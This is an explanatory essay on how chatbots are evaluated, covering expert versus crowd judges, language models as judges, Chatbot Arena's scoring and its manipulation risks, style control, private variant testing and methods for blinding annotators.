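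The contest's organisers had used cheaper judges for years. Until 2016, the official rankings relied on judgments by the contest's participants. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) reports that in 2019 translation researchers supplied about a third of the judgments and crowdworkers the rest. Only about half of the crowdworkers' judgments came from people who had passed quality control. Based on these judgments, some systems appeared to match or beat human translators.

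Expert judges can also reverse a result when there are no errors to catch. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared short passages by AI models with passages by trained writers, all imitating well-known authors. The judges were 28 people from postgraduate writing programmes and 516 college-educated readers. The table shows how often each group chose the AI passage for writing quality, with the first row calculated from the published odds ratios.

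| AI method | Trained writers as judges | General readers as judges |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and examples only | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned on the author's books | 58% | 70% |

When the AI was given only instructions and examples, the trained writers clearly preferred the human passages and the general readers preferred the AI ones. The general readers hardly agreed with one another (kappa of 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers), but there were hundreds of them, enough to show a small shared preference clearly. Their low agreement reflects varied taste, and a publisher selling to general readers would want to know what they like.

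The trained writers weren't neutral judges, because they had written the human passages (though none judged their own) and AI competes with them for work. They still preferred the fine-tuned AI's passages, so they weren't simply voting against AI. However, fine-tuning also removed clichés and other signs of AI writing, so some of the judges may no longer have known which passages were AI-written.

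Other comparisons found smaller differences between groups. In the MT-Bench study, the researchers judged some answers themselves. On the first part of the questions, excluding ties, they agreed with the outside judges 83% of the time, and those judges agreed with one another 81% of the time. This suggests that the two groups judged in broadly similar ways. But the researchers had built Vicuna, one of the six models, and the agreement rate can't show whether they favored it, for the same reason as with LIMA.

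*HELM Instruct* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) used two groups of crowdworkers and no experts. Sixteen workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a second group hired through Scale AI, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude all rated the same answers from four models. The judges differed most on whether answers were concise and easy to understand. To qualify, the workers had to give ratings close to the researchers' own on 17 test examples. Screening like this removes careless workers, but it also removes people who disagree with the developers in good faith, which makes the crowd's ratings a little more like the staff's.

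### Language models as substitute judges

A language model can judge thousands of pairs of answers in the time a person takes to judge a few. In LIMA's 50 comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with one another. In the MT-Bench study, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human judges on 85% of comparisons, while two humans agreed on 81%.

GPT-4 can agree with people more often than they agree with each other without being a better judge than a person. Zheng and colleagues point out that if three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs agrees. A model that votes A agrees with two of the three people. A judge with ordinary taste and few lapses will therefore match individuals more often than they match each other. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether chatbots leave users in control of their decisions, found a similar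 pattern with OpenAI's o3. It came closer to the crowdworkers' average rating than individual crowdworkers did, with agreement of 0.58 against 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers tended to side with o3 when it disagreed with the workers, but this is weaker support for o3 than it seems because they had written the criteria it applied.

LIMA's results show that the choice of judge can change the outcome considerably, even when the judges agree at a respectable rate. LIMA's lead over DaVinci003 was doubtful when crowdworkers judged but clear when GPT-4 did. GPT-4 also gave itself a bigger lead over LIMA than the crowdworkers did, but it widened every other gap too, so this is weak evidence that it favours its own answers.

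Model judges are more reliable on averages than on single answers. In *HELM Instruct*, GPT-4's ratings correlated with the crowds' at 0.66 and 0.56 for individual answers, but at 0.85 and 0.90 for average scores on whole sets of prompts. Averaging cancels random errors but not shared ones. In the study by Gudibande and colleagues, GPT-4's ratings of the ChatGPT copies followed the same trends as the crowdworkers' ratings, but favored ChatGPT slightly more. Adding a model judge with a bias toward the same confident style would have made the wrong conclusion look better supported.

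Zheng and colleagues measured several weaknesses in the models used as judges in 2023. GPT-4's verdict stayed the same in only 65% of cases when the order of two similar answers was swapped. On a set of maths questions, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials, though it could solve some of those problems when asked directly. It failed in only three trials when it first solved each problem separately and then judged the answers with its own solution in view. Newer models are much better at maths, but a developer should still show the judge each pair in both orders and give it a reference answer where one exists.

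Experts can also pass some of their knowledge to a model by writing criteria for it to apply. In *PRBench* (2025), experts and models checked answers to 101 professional tasks against such criteria. Two experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.59, and OpenAI's o4-mini agreed with the experts at 0.60. People had already decided which points an answer should mention, which is harder than checking whether it mentions them.

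Without such a list, a model may judge more like a well-informed general reader. Hwang and colleagues compared experts' preferences between research reports with an automatic score based on judgments by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The score matched the experts' choices 65% of the time on questions in or near their field, and 57% on questions they had written about topics they knew intimately. With only 60 and 75 comparisons, the gap could be due to chance. But in a follow-up on which passages were relevant, experts also deferred to the model more often when they knew the topic less well.

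Developers should check a model judge against people on enough prompts of the kind it will be judging. *SHARD* reports that its judge, Google's Gemma 4 31B, agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers on helpfulness in 76% of cases. The check covered about 50 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from 64% to 88%. It also doesn't show how well the judge would agree with experts.

### Matching the judges to the prompts

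Hwang and colleagues recommend choosing annotators to fit the purpose of the evaluation, with true specialists for details that only they can assess and less specialised judges to represent general users. For a chatbot study, this can become a rule that the team applies to each prompt: *send it to people like those who would ask it, unless they couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one in the time available. In that case, add someone who could.*

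Ordinary users are the right judges of an invitation to a book club, even if an expert would dislike its cheerful tone. For code, the team can run the program and ask a programmer to judge the rest. For medical or legal advice, users can say which answer they find clearer, but someone qualified in that area has to judge whether it's correct. The team should report clarity and correctness separately, because a combined score would let a pleasant tone make up for a dangerous mistake.

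Staff can test the instructions and look into disagreements, but their verdicts shouldn't decide the headline result. If a small team has to rely on staff verdicts, it can follow OpenAI's example and have outsiders who supplied no training data repeat part of the comparison.

Mixing judges also saves money. At the prices above, one verdict on each of 250 everyday prompts at $1 and 50 specialist prompts at $8 would cost $650, compared with $2,400 if experts judged them all. The team should assign the prompts to judges before anyone sees the answers.

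## Real users as prompt writers and judges

Developers can also enter their model in an arena, where the person who asks the question judges the answers. LMSYS, the group that made Vicuna, opened the best-known one, Chatbot Arena, in April 2023. The project has since become a company, first called LMArena and now Arena.

### From a vote to a score

In the procedure described in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a user types any prompt, and the site sends it to two unnamed models. The user picks the better answer, or chooses "tie" or "both are bad". Anyone who can't decide yet can keep chatting with both models. After the vote, the site reveals the models' names, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, later votes on those answers don't count towards the rankings.

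A model's plain win rate would depend on which opponents it happened to meet. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking competitors who haven't all played one another. Each model gets a score, and the gap between two scores sets the chance that one beats the other:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400))

A program searches for the scores that make the votes most likely. On Arena's text leaderboard in late 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had a score of 1506 and GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had 1475. With a 31-point lead, Claude should win 1/(1 + 10^(−31/400)), or about 54%, of the votes between the two, counting a tie as half a win. Claude costs roughly 190 times as much as GLM. Against gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model with a score of 1317, Claude should win about 75%.

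The formula also covers models that have never been compared directly. If A beats B 60% of the time, its odds are 1.5 to 1. If B has the same odds against C, the formula predicts odds of 2.25 to 1 for A against C, or 69%. Because the formula treats strength as a single quantity, the prediction will be wrong if C is good at exactly what A is bad at.

### What the arena repairs

In a chatbot arena, users write the prompts and judge the responses, so developers can't choose the judges or discard prompts their model handles badly. New prompts arrive every day, so there is no fixed test set to leak. Users also judge responses to their own prompts, so they know what they meant to ask. Chiang and colleagues report that the users' votes agree well with those of expert raters.

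Arenas also collect far more votes than a developer could afford to pay for. Arena waits for at least 1,000 votes on a model before listing it. Its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reports in *$100M in eight months* that it had collected more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations by mid-2026, with over 10 million visitors a month.

Arena makes its money from AI Evaluations, a service launched in September 2025. It sells laboratories and other companies detailed analyses of how their models perform with Arena's users (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). Annualised revenue rose from about $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million in June 2026. *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* (UA.News) reports the company's latest funding round, from October.

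The company therefore earns money from some of the developers it ranks. LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the laboratories it worked with. There is no evidence that payment buys a better rank. Arena publishes its ranking code and part of its data, so outsiders can check much of the calculation, but they can't check the votes that Arena keeps private, and the company has a reason to keep large customers happy.

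### Who votes, and on what

Arena's voters are self-selected. The company describes them as a mixture of AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but it doesn't sample them from any defined population. The 240,000 votes that Chiang and colleagues analysed came from about 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. The 2026 totals amount to fewer than one vote for every eight conversations, partly because users aren't asked to vote in some parts of the site.

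Singh and colleagues argue that the users are disproportionately software developers, which would explain the many puzzles and maths problems. They cite a sample of 33,000 arena conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The site also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which excluded requests for help with a long report.

The mix of prompts also changes over time. Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. Russian went from 1% to 16% by December 2024. A model that is good at Russian could have gained points over this period without improving.

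Such shifts in the prompt mix distort rankings more when old models leave the arena, because all of those models' votes come from the earlier mix. Singh and colleagues simulated four models on two kinds of task, one common early on and the other common later. Retiring one model halfway through changed the order of the other three. By their count, 205 of the arena's 243 public models had effectively stopped receiving votes, though Arena had officially listed only 47 as retired. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models.

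Separate leaderboards help account for differences in what people ask. Arena has them for several languages and, since November 2025, for eight occupational fields, including law and medicine. Another covers only expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5% of the total according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). A hospital choosing a chatbot would learn more from the medical ranking than from the overall one. But people who ask a medical question usually don't know the answer, so they can vote for a confident but wrong response, just as crowdworkers can.

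Even a large crowd asks many of the same questions. Singh and colleagues found that repeats made up an average of 20% of the prompts that Cohere's models received between November 2024 and April 2025, with a monthly high of 26.5%. Such repetition gives an advantage to developers who have trained on earlier arena prompts, as in Cohere's experiment. Since July 2025 the operators have limited how often the most common prompts can count, which removes about 10% of votes, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025).

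### Careless and dishonest votes

Some people vote without reading the responses. If a tenth of voters click at random, a model that careful voters prefer 60% of the time will win 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 50% = 59% of votes. On the arena's scale, its lead shrinks from 70 points to 63. Random votes therefore narrow the gaps between models' scores, but they don't favour any model.

Votes from someone who wants a particular model to win are more dangerous. If a model has won 1,500 of 3,000 votes against opponents of equal strength and a supporter adds 150 false wins, its score rises by about 17 points. In late 2026, three models from the top of Arena's price comparison were within six points of one another, at 1506, 1505 and 1500.

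To cheat like this, a voter has to work out which model wrote which answer. The crude way is to ask the models their names, but the operators filter out conversations that try this, which account for under 4% of votes. A voter can also recognize a model by its style. Singh and colleagues cite studies in which researchers identified models from their answers and showed that targeted votes could change rankings cheaply. They add that Arena tells developers when testing of their model begins and under what alias, which could make manipulation easier.

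Chiang and colleagues describe one defence against false votes. The system calculates how unusual each vote is compared with earlier votes on the same pair of models, then combines these figures for each user. Someone who keeps voting for a model that usually loses soon stands out. An attacker who votes normally most of the time, or spreads false votes over many accounts, is harder to catch. Arena also limits votes per IP address, and in September 2025 it began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns.

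The website can also bias votes. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons partway through. It found that voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier replies. Arena now estimates both effects and subtracts them from the scores.

### Length and formatting

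Voters tend to like long, neatly formatted answers. In August 2024 LMSYS (2024) introduced "style control", which adjusts for four features of an answer: its length and the number of headings, bold phrases and list items. The adjustment adds terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + (weight of each feature × difference in that feature)

The program estimates the weights and the strengths together from the votes. Suppose model A wins 60% of votes against model B, a lead of 70 points, and usually writes longer answers. If the extra length is worth 40 points, A's adjusted lead is 30 points, so it would win about 54% of votes if both models wrote answers of the same length.

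Style control changed the ranking on difficult prompts. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to tie with OpenAI's chatgpt-4o-latest for first place, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose to third. The operators now apply style control by default on the main text leaderboard. In August 2025, they suspended it for models that search the web, after noticing that style affects votes on those models differently.

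Style control can't separate padding from substance, so when a longer answer wins by including a useful step that the shorter one left out, the adjustment removes credit the model deserved. It also doesn't correct for anything outside the four features, such as flattery or emojis. The unadjusted score is more useful for learning which chatbot people enjoy, while the adjusted score is a better, though imperfect, guide to content. If a model's score drops sharply after adjustment, much of its popularity probably comes from presentation.

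### Publishing the best of several scores

Developers can test unreleased models on the arena under code names. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such models from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and 16 more on the arena for images. Google had ten on the main arena between January and March 2025. The researchers identified each model's developer by asking the model who had made it, so some attributions may be wrong. Developers could see the results privately and didn't have to publish them all.

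Publishing only the highest score from several tests inflates the result, just as picking the best of several versions on a fixed prompt set does. The highest score likely comes from a test where the voters and their questions happened to suit the model.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the arena itself by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily explain the 17-point gap. They also submitted two close variants of a larger model, Aya Vision 32B, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. That 38-point gap is slightly larger than chance would usually produce, so one variant was probably better.

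The expected inflation can be estimated from a score's standard error, which is about 11 points after 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents with no ties, and about 6 after 3,000. Multiplying the standard error by the average value of the largest of several random draws gives the following figures for identical models tested separately.

| Copies tested | Inflation with 1,000 votes each | Inflation with 3,000 votes each |
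|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

An extra 22 points raises an even chance of winning a vote only to 53%, but it can move a model several places.

In practice the variants differ, and picking the one with the highest score also finds a better model. Suppose ten variants have true scores that vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, and luck adds variation of the same size. On average, the highest score will be about 22 points above the group's mean, with half of that gap coming from real quality and half from luck.

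In its published reply, Arena estimated the inflation at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is close to the 14 in the table, which would fall to 12 if three in ten votes were ties. A simulation by Singh and colleagues suggested a much larger effect, but their paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 for 20 in another. Arena pointed out that such figures depend on how much the simulated models vary, which Singh and colleagues had chosen. Arena's estimate is more believable as a measure of luck alone.

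The reply also objected that the two identical models had overlapping confidence intervals, so their scores weren't meaningfully different. This is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because publishing the higher of two scores that differ only by chance still inflates the published score.

Arena also rejected the charge of favouritism. It said that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised. Arena answered the charge of secrecy by citing a March 2024 policy that mentioned preview tests of new models (LMSYS, 2024). But it also promised to state explicitly that developers could test multiple variants, which suggests that the old policy hadn't made this clear.

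### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score, including those from private tests, and to limit each developer to a fixed number of variants, such as three at a time. Arena did neither, and its current rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allow developers to test multiple variants, receive the results privately, and withdraw an unreleased model before its score settles. LMArena had defended early testing as good when it helps models suit the preferences of millions of people.

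Arena relies on new votes instead. Since September 2025, it has marked the score of any model it first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released version. This works if the final score depends mainly on the new votes. If Arena combined 3,000 votes from the private test with 3,000 new ones, half the inflation would remain. Using only the new votes would remove it. Arena can do this, as it showed in July 2026 when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, although it gave no reason.

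Testing more variants gives a developer an advantage even when scores come from fresh votes, because the developer still releases the variant that arena users liked best. The advantage in pleasing those users is real, but it may not help anyone else. Printing the number of variants tested next to each score would be a simple improvement.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 with an arena score of 1417, which put it in second place. But the score belonged to an "experimental chat version" of the model, not the one Meta released for download. The arena's operators said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the arena version "to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's reading of their policy wasn't what they expected from developers.

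The operators published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons, in which it often gave long, chatty answers full of emojis. They also added the downloadable version to the arena, where it entered in about 32nd place. The gap between the two versions is far too large to be due to chance. The experimental version may well have deserved its score, but people who chose Maverick because of that score got a different model.

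Arena's current rules require a developer who wants a score published at launch, before the model is generally available, to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. An earlier version of the rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), let developers choose the standing instructions their model received during testing. The current version does not mention this option.

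### Panels of known people

Other organisations recruit voters whose backgrounds they know, so they can compare groups. If the sample is unbalanced, they can weight each group's votes to match its share of the intended users. A developer can reweight types of prompt in much the same way.

Prolific, a company that recruits people for research, used this method for HUMAINE (2025). More than 23,000 people in Britain and the United States talked with pairs of models drawn from a set of 28, and Prolific weighted the results to match census data. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall. Voters' preferences differed more by age than by any other characteristic Prolific examined, and some models' ranks changed considerably between age groups. An arena whose users are mostly young could therefore produce a different ranking from one with a typical mix of ages.

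The researchers also asked people to compare the models on separate qualities. About 10% of verdicts on the overall winner were ties, compared with 65% on trust, ethics and safety. People may not have been able to judge safety from an ordinary conversation, or the models may not have differed much. In either case, an overall preference gives little information about safety.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, including samples chosen to resemble the British and American populations. Participants talked with 21 models and rated their answers. People from different backgrounds raised different topics, and the models' ranks varied between regions. Both the prompts and the ratings therefore depended on who took part, which matters for arenas because their users supply both.

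Scale AI's SEAL Showdown draws its voters from the company's network of contributors and can break down its results by traits such as age, education and country. A table from around the start of 2026 lists about 7,400 to 23,800 votes per model. With 7,400 votes, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about one percentage point, so the makeup of the contributor pool probably affects the results more than chance does.

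A paid panel participant may ask a question just because the study requires one, and then has less reason than an arena user to care about the answer. Weighting corrects only for characteristics the organisers recorded, so a panel with the right mix of ages could still contain too many people who enjoy testing chatbots.

### Developers' claims beside arena ratings

Several chatbots from 2023 have both a result from their developers and an arena rating. The ratings below come from LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (June 2023), and the last column applies the Bradley–Terry formula to them. Guanaco comes from *QLoRA* (2023), in which Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues introduced a way to fine-tune large models with less memory. They tested Guanaco on Vicuna's 80 questions with GPT-4 as the judge.

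| Model | Developers' result | Arena rating | Rival's rating | Implied chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 92% of ChatGPT's total score | 1061 | 1130 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 40% |
| Guanaco 33B | 97.8% of ChatGPT's score | 1065 | 1130 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 41% |
| Koala 13B | level with Alpaca on one prompt set, nearly 20 points ahead on another | 992 | 930 (Alpaca 13B) | 59% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time.

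The first two rows aren't necessarily evidence of exaggeration, because a chatbot's share of a rival's score is different from its chance of winning a comparison. If ChatGPT scored 9 out of 10 on every question and Vicuna scored 8.3, Vicuna would have 92% of ChatGPT's score but lose every comparison. Vicuna could also have 92% and win most comparisons if it scored slightly higher on most questions and failed badly on a few.

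Koala's results are easier to compare with the arena's, since both come from people choosing between two answers. If ties count as half a win, Koala's lead of nearly 20 points on the Koala prompts equals a win rate of almost 60%, and its draw on Alpaca's prompts equals 50%. The arena's 59% is close to the result on the Koala prompts, which supports the Koala team's argument that those prompts were closer to real use, though the arena may have tested a different version of Alpaca.

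Dettmers and colleagues also used GPT-4's judgments on Vicuna's questions to calculate ratings on the arena's scale. Guanaco 33B scored 992, Vicuna 974 and ChatGPT 966, which gives Guanaco a 54% chance of beating ChatGPT. The arena's own ratings reverse that order and give Guanaco a 41% chance. The scale is the same, but the prompts and judges differ, and either could explain the reversal.

Guanaco's ratings of 992 and 1065 also show why readers shouldn't compare ratings from different lists. Each list has its own zero point, so only the gaps between ratings on the same list are meaningful. Arena ratings from different dates aren't comparable either, because the voters, prompts and calculation have all changed since 2023. To check a developer's claim against an arena, a reader should find both models on the same leaderboard on the same date and confirm that the entry is the version the developer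 released.

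## Keeping annotators from knowing which system wrote which answer

Even well-chosen annotators may rate an answer higher or lower because of which system they think wrote it. Arenas hide the models' names until after the vote, and developers who run their own studies must do this themselves. Removing the names is easy, but annotators may still recognise a chatbot by its formatting, citations or speed.

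### What to hide, and from whom

| Clue | What the team can do |
|---|---|
| System name or logo | Show neutral letters and reassign them for every pair |
| Position on the screen | Put each model on the left in a random half of the pairs |
| Citation style | Convert all citations to one format |
| Formatting | Show both answers in the same font, with headings and lists displayed the same way |
| Speed | Generate the answers beforehand and show both at once, complete |
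| Phrases such as "as a model made by Google" | Have a script replace the name with a neutral phrase in every answer |

Reassigning the letters that label the systems is easy to overlook. In *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026), participants rated texts by four language models in academic, professional and personal contexts. The researchers hid the providers' names and shuffled the order of the texts, but "Model A" was the same model throughout for each participant, so someone who liked its first text could expect to like its next one.

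Some people tend to prefer the answer on one side of the screen, as Arena's voters did with the left. If annotators pick the left-hand answer 54% of the time when two answers are equally good, developers who always put their own model on the left will report a 54% win rate against an equally good rival. Choosing sides by coin toss for each of 300 pairs typically cuts this four-point bias to about a quarter of a point, and putting each model on the left exactly 150 times removes it.

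The team should also record the order in which the answers appeared. If its model wins 58% of comparisons on the left and 50% on the right, position shifts the win rate by four points either way, and the average of 54% is the fair estimate. When annotators rank more than two answers, the team can estimate how much each position shifts an answer's rank and subtract that. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues did this for language models that ranked eight medical answers at a time in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026).

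People who don't judge the answers can also bias the result if they know which system wrote each one, such as when they decide which answers are too garbled or incomplete to use. Suppose two models win 150 comparisons each, and a colleague who knows the sources throws out 15 of the rival's wins as faulty. The developer's model now has 150 wins out of 285, or 53%. A fixed rule is safer but can still favour one model. For example, leaving out any answer that a model failed to produce means an unreliable model isn't penalised for its failures. Khan (2026) used this rule in *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* and acknowledged that it could bias the selection.

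The team can label the models X and Y in the data file until the analyst has decided how to count ties and which careless annotators to exclude, and has finished the calculations. This helps less when everyone knows which model is expected to win, so the team should also write down the rules for these decisions in advance.

### How a blind study leaks

Chatbots from different companies have recognisable habits. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, had 34 models from 11 companies write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked five language models to name the company behind each text without a list to choose from. Three of the five correctly identified about 98% or more of the texts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but at most 35% of those from the other eight companies.

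Those three detectors also explained their answers, and gave similar descriptions of each company's style. They described OpenAI's models as hedging their claims and leaving out the comma before "and" in a list. In their descriptions, Anthropic's Claude had a dry wit, ended its stories quietly and put spaces around its dashes, while Google's Gemini used a lot of adjectives and clichés. A script can standardise commas and dashes, but removing dry wit would mean rewriting the answer.

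Because the detectors were language models, the 98% figure doesn't measure what human annotators can do. It applies more directly to studies that use a model as the judge, where hiding the names may not hide the source. Two versions from the same company may be harder to tell apart. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the best detector, named the exact version for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

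Removing the formatting isn't enough to hide which system wrote an answer. For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers trained software to recognise which model had written a text. Word choice helped a great deal, and formatting helped only moderately. The software was still more than 90% accurate on texts that had been rephrased or translated.

Annotators who use ChatGPT every day may recognise its answers, or may prefer its style because they are used to it. Blinding can't remove that preference. The team can ask annotators which chatbots they use and report the results separately for each group.

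Developers are the hardest annotators to blind. They know their model's style, as LIMA's developers did, and may remember how it handled a particular prompt from reading hundreds of its outputs.

### What an "AI" label does to human verdicts

The clearest experiment on source labels compares AI with a human writer. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one incident on a bus in many styles. GPT-4 wrote a version of each. The researchers showed 556 people five pairs each and asked which passage better matched the intended style.

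Each person was randomly assigned to see no source labels, correct labels or swapped labels. Those who saw no labels also saw no mention of AI. Thirteen language models did the same task.

| Labels | People choosing GPT-4's passage | Language models choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

When human judges saw correct labels, GPT-4's share fell by 7.5 points, turning a small lead into a near-tie. Swapped labels raised its share by about six points. Measured as a difference in wins, the drop with correct labels is twice as large, from about +11 to −4.

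However, one label named Queneau and his translator and the other named GPT-4, so some of the effect may come from a famous author's prestige. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" and found a similar bias, but only with language models as judges.

*Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024) reports a larger shift in a comparison of human texts with texts by ChatGPT, Claude and Llama. Where the AI had rephrased a text, people chose the AI version 51.2% of the time without labels and 68.4% of the time when the researchers falsely labelled it as human-written.

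Source labels affect readers' trust in some answers more than others. In one experiment in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, 100 people read medical answers with randomly assigned source labels. A label crediting a doctor raised their trust in accurate AI answers but had no detectable effect on their trust in inaccurate ones.

Research on news is more mixed. *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"* reviewed 47 studies, 28 of which had usable results on credibility. Most of those 28 reported that crediting an article to AI had no effect, or had one only under certain conditions. The two experiments with large shifts asked people to choose between a text labelled human and one labelled AI, which may make the label harder to ignore than a byline.

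Leaving off a label can affect how people judge a text. When participants in *Label Over Logic?* (2026) ranked types of online comment by source, they put those with no stated source last, below comments credited to AI. A chatbot study should therefore hide both systems' names or neither, because a blank next to a well-known name could make annotators suspicious.

### What a product name does

Most chatbot studies compare two AI systems, so a general dislike of AI should affect both. Developers need to know whether people judge an answer differently when it is labeled ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. There is little evidence on this from human judges, and the closest experiments don't isolate the effect of the name.

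In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026), 365 people chose between a large language model and a small, energy-efficient one. Those who chose the "eco-friendly" model reported lower satisfaction and quality, though both groups wrote similar prompts. The researchers call this a placebo effect. The result suggests that a model's description can affect people's opinion of its answers, but participants chose their own model, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

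*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* describes two experiments in which 1,222 people received the same information from imitations of ChatGPT, Amazon's Alexa or Wikipedia. In the first experiment, the imitations carried the real brand names. But the ChatGPT version typed out its reply, the Alexa version spoke and the Wikipedia version was a still page, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the brand from that of the presentation. The finding that conversational presentation increases credibility judgements is also a reason to present both chatbots' answers in the same way.

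A popular website let people compare GPT-5 with its predecessor GPT-4o without seeing the models' names. According to VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o*, a slight majority of those who posted their results preferred GPT-5. These people chose to take part and share their scores, and there was no version that showed the names for comparison.

To test whether system names affect verdicts, a study could show annotators the same pairs of chatbot answers with no names, with true names and with swapped names. Detecting a 7.5-point shift between two of these conditions with 80% power would take about 700 verdicts per condition. The result might not last, because companies' reputations change.

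Researchers have tested whether product names sway language models acting as judges, with conflicting results. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judged one another's answers. Claude preferred its own answers 46.7% of the time when they were unlabeled and 60% when they were labeled with the true names. False names caused the largest shifts in preference.

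Ansari and colleagues found almost the opposite with newer models. Each of eight models ranked all eight models' answers to 200 medical questions, once with names hidden and once with names shown. With names hidden, models placed their own answers an average of 1.24 positions higher than the other judges did. Showing the names reduced this self-preference slightly, to 1.15 positions. The result can't be carried over to people, but it suggests that model judges respond mostly to something in the answers, such as their style, so hiding the names leaves most of their self-preference in place.

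### Asking annotators to guess

A team can check its blinding by asking annotators, after each verdict, which of the two answers came from the developer's model. Random guessing would be right half the time.

Suppose annotators guess which system wrote which answer in 100 pairs and get 65 right. Random guessing would get 50 right on average, with a standard error of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. The result is three standard errors above that, a gap that chance alone would produce less than 1% of the time. Annotators might have recognised the source in 30 pairs and guessed the other 70 at random, getting 35 of those right. Allowing for sampling error, they could have recognised the source in anywhere from about 11 to 49 pairs.

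This assumes the guesses are independent. If five people made 20 guesses each, one annotator who was always right could account for ten of the 15 extra correct guesses.

The next step is to see whether right and wrong guessers reached different verdicts. These are imaginary results, with no ties:

| Guess | Pairs | Wins for the developer's model | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 65 | 42 | 65% |
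| Wrong | 35 | 16 | 46% |

The gap is 19 points, with a margin of error of 20, so it could be due to chance. With this share of correct guesses, the team would need about 860 guesses to detect a ten-point gap with 80% power. A sample big enough to reveal a leak can therefore be much too small to show whether the leak affected the verdicts.

If the gap were real and due to favouritism, the team could estimate how much favouritism raised the developer's win rate. Annotators who guessed right correctly believed that the developer's answer came from the developer, while those who guessed wrong believed this of the rival's answer. If this belief helps either answer by the same amount, the developer's win rate without it would be midway between the first group's 65% and the second group's 46%, or about 55%. The overall win rate was 58%, so favouritism would have added about three points.

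A higher win rate for the developer's model among annotators who correctly guessed which answer was its own can't prove that the guesses influenced the verdicts, because the verdicts may have influenced the guesses. Suppose nobody recognises either model, but every annotator assumes the better answer is the developer's. If the developer's model wins 65 of 100 comparisons, 65 guesses will be right. Its win rate will be 100% where the guess was right and 0% where it was wrong, even though the blinding was perfect.

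People seem to guess who or what made something partly from how much they like it. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether 50 pictures were made by a human or AI. People were 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite, after allowing for differences between people and between pictures. This was equally true of AI-made favourites.

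Chen and colleagues found the same pattern when 230 people rated poems before guessing who wrote them. For each extra point on a seven-point scale, the chance of a "human" guess was 11.5 percentage points higher. Asking for ratings first therefore doesn't make the two judgments independent. People may already suspect who wrote a poem while reading it, and Chen and colleagues say they can't tell from their data which judgment drives the other. This evidence comes from pictures and poems, but annotators comparing chatbots could reason in the same way.

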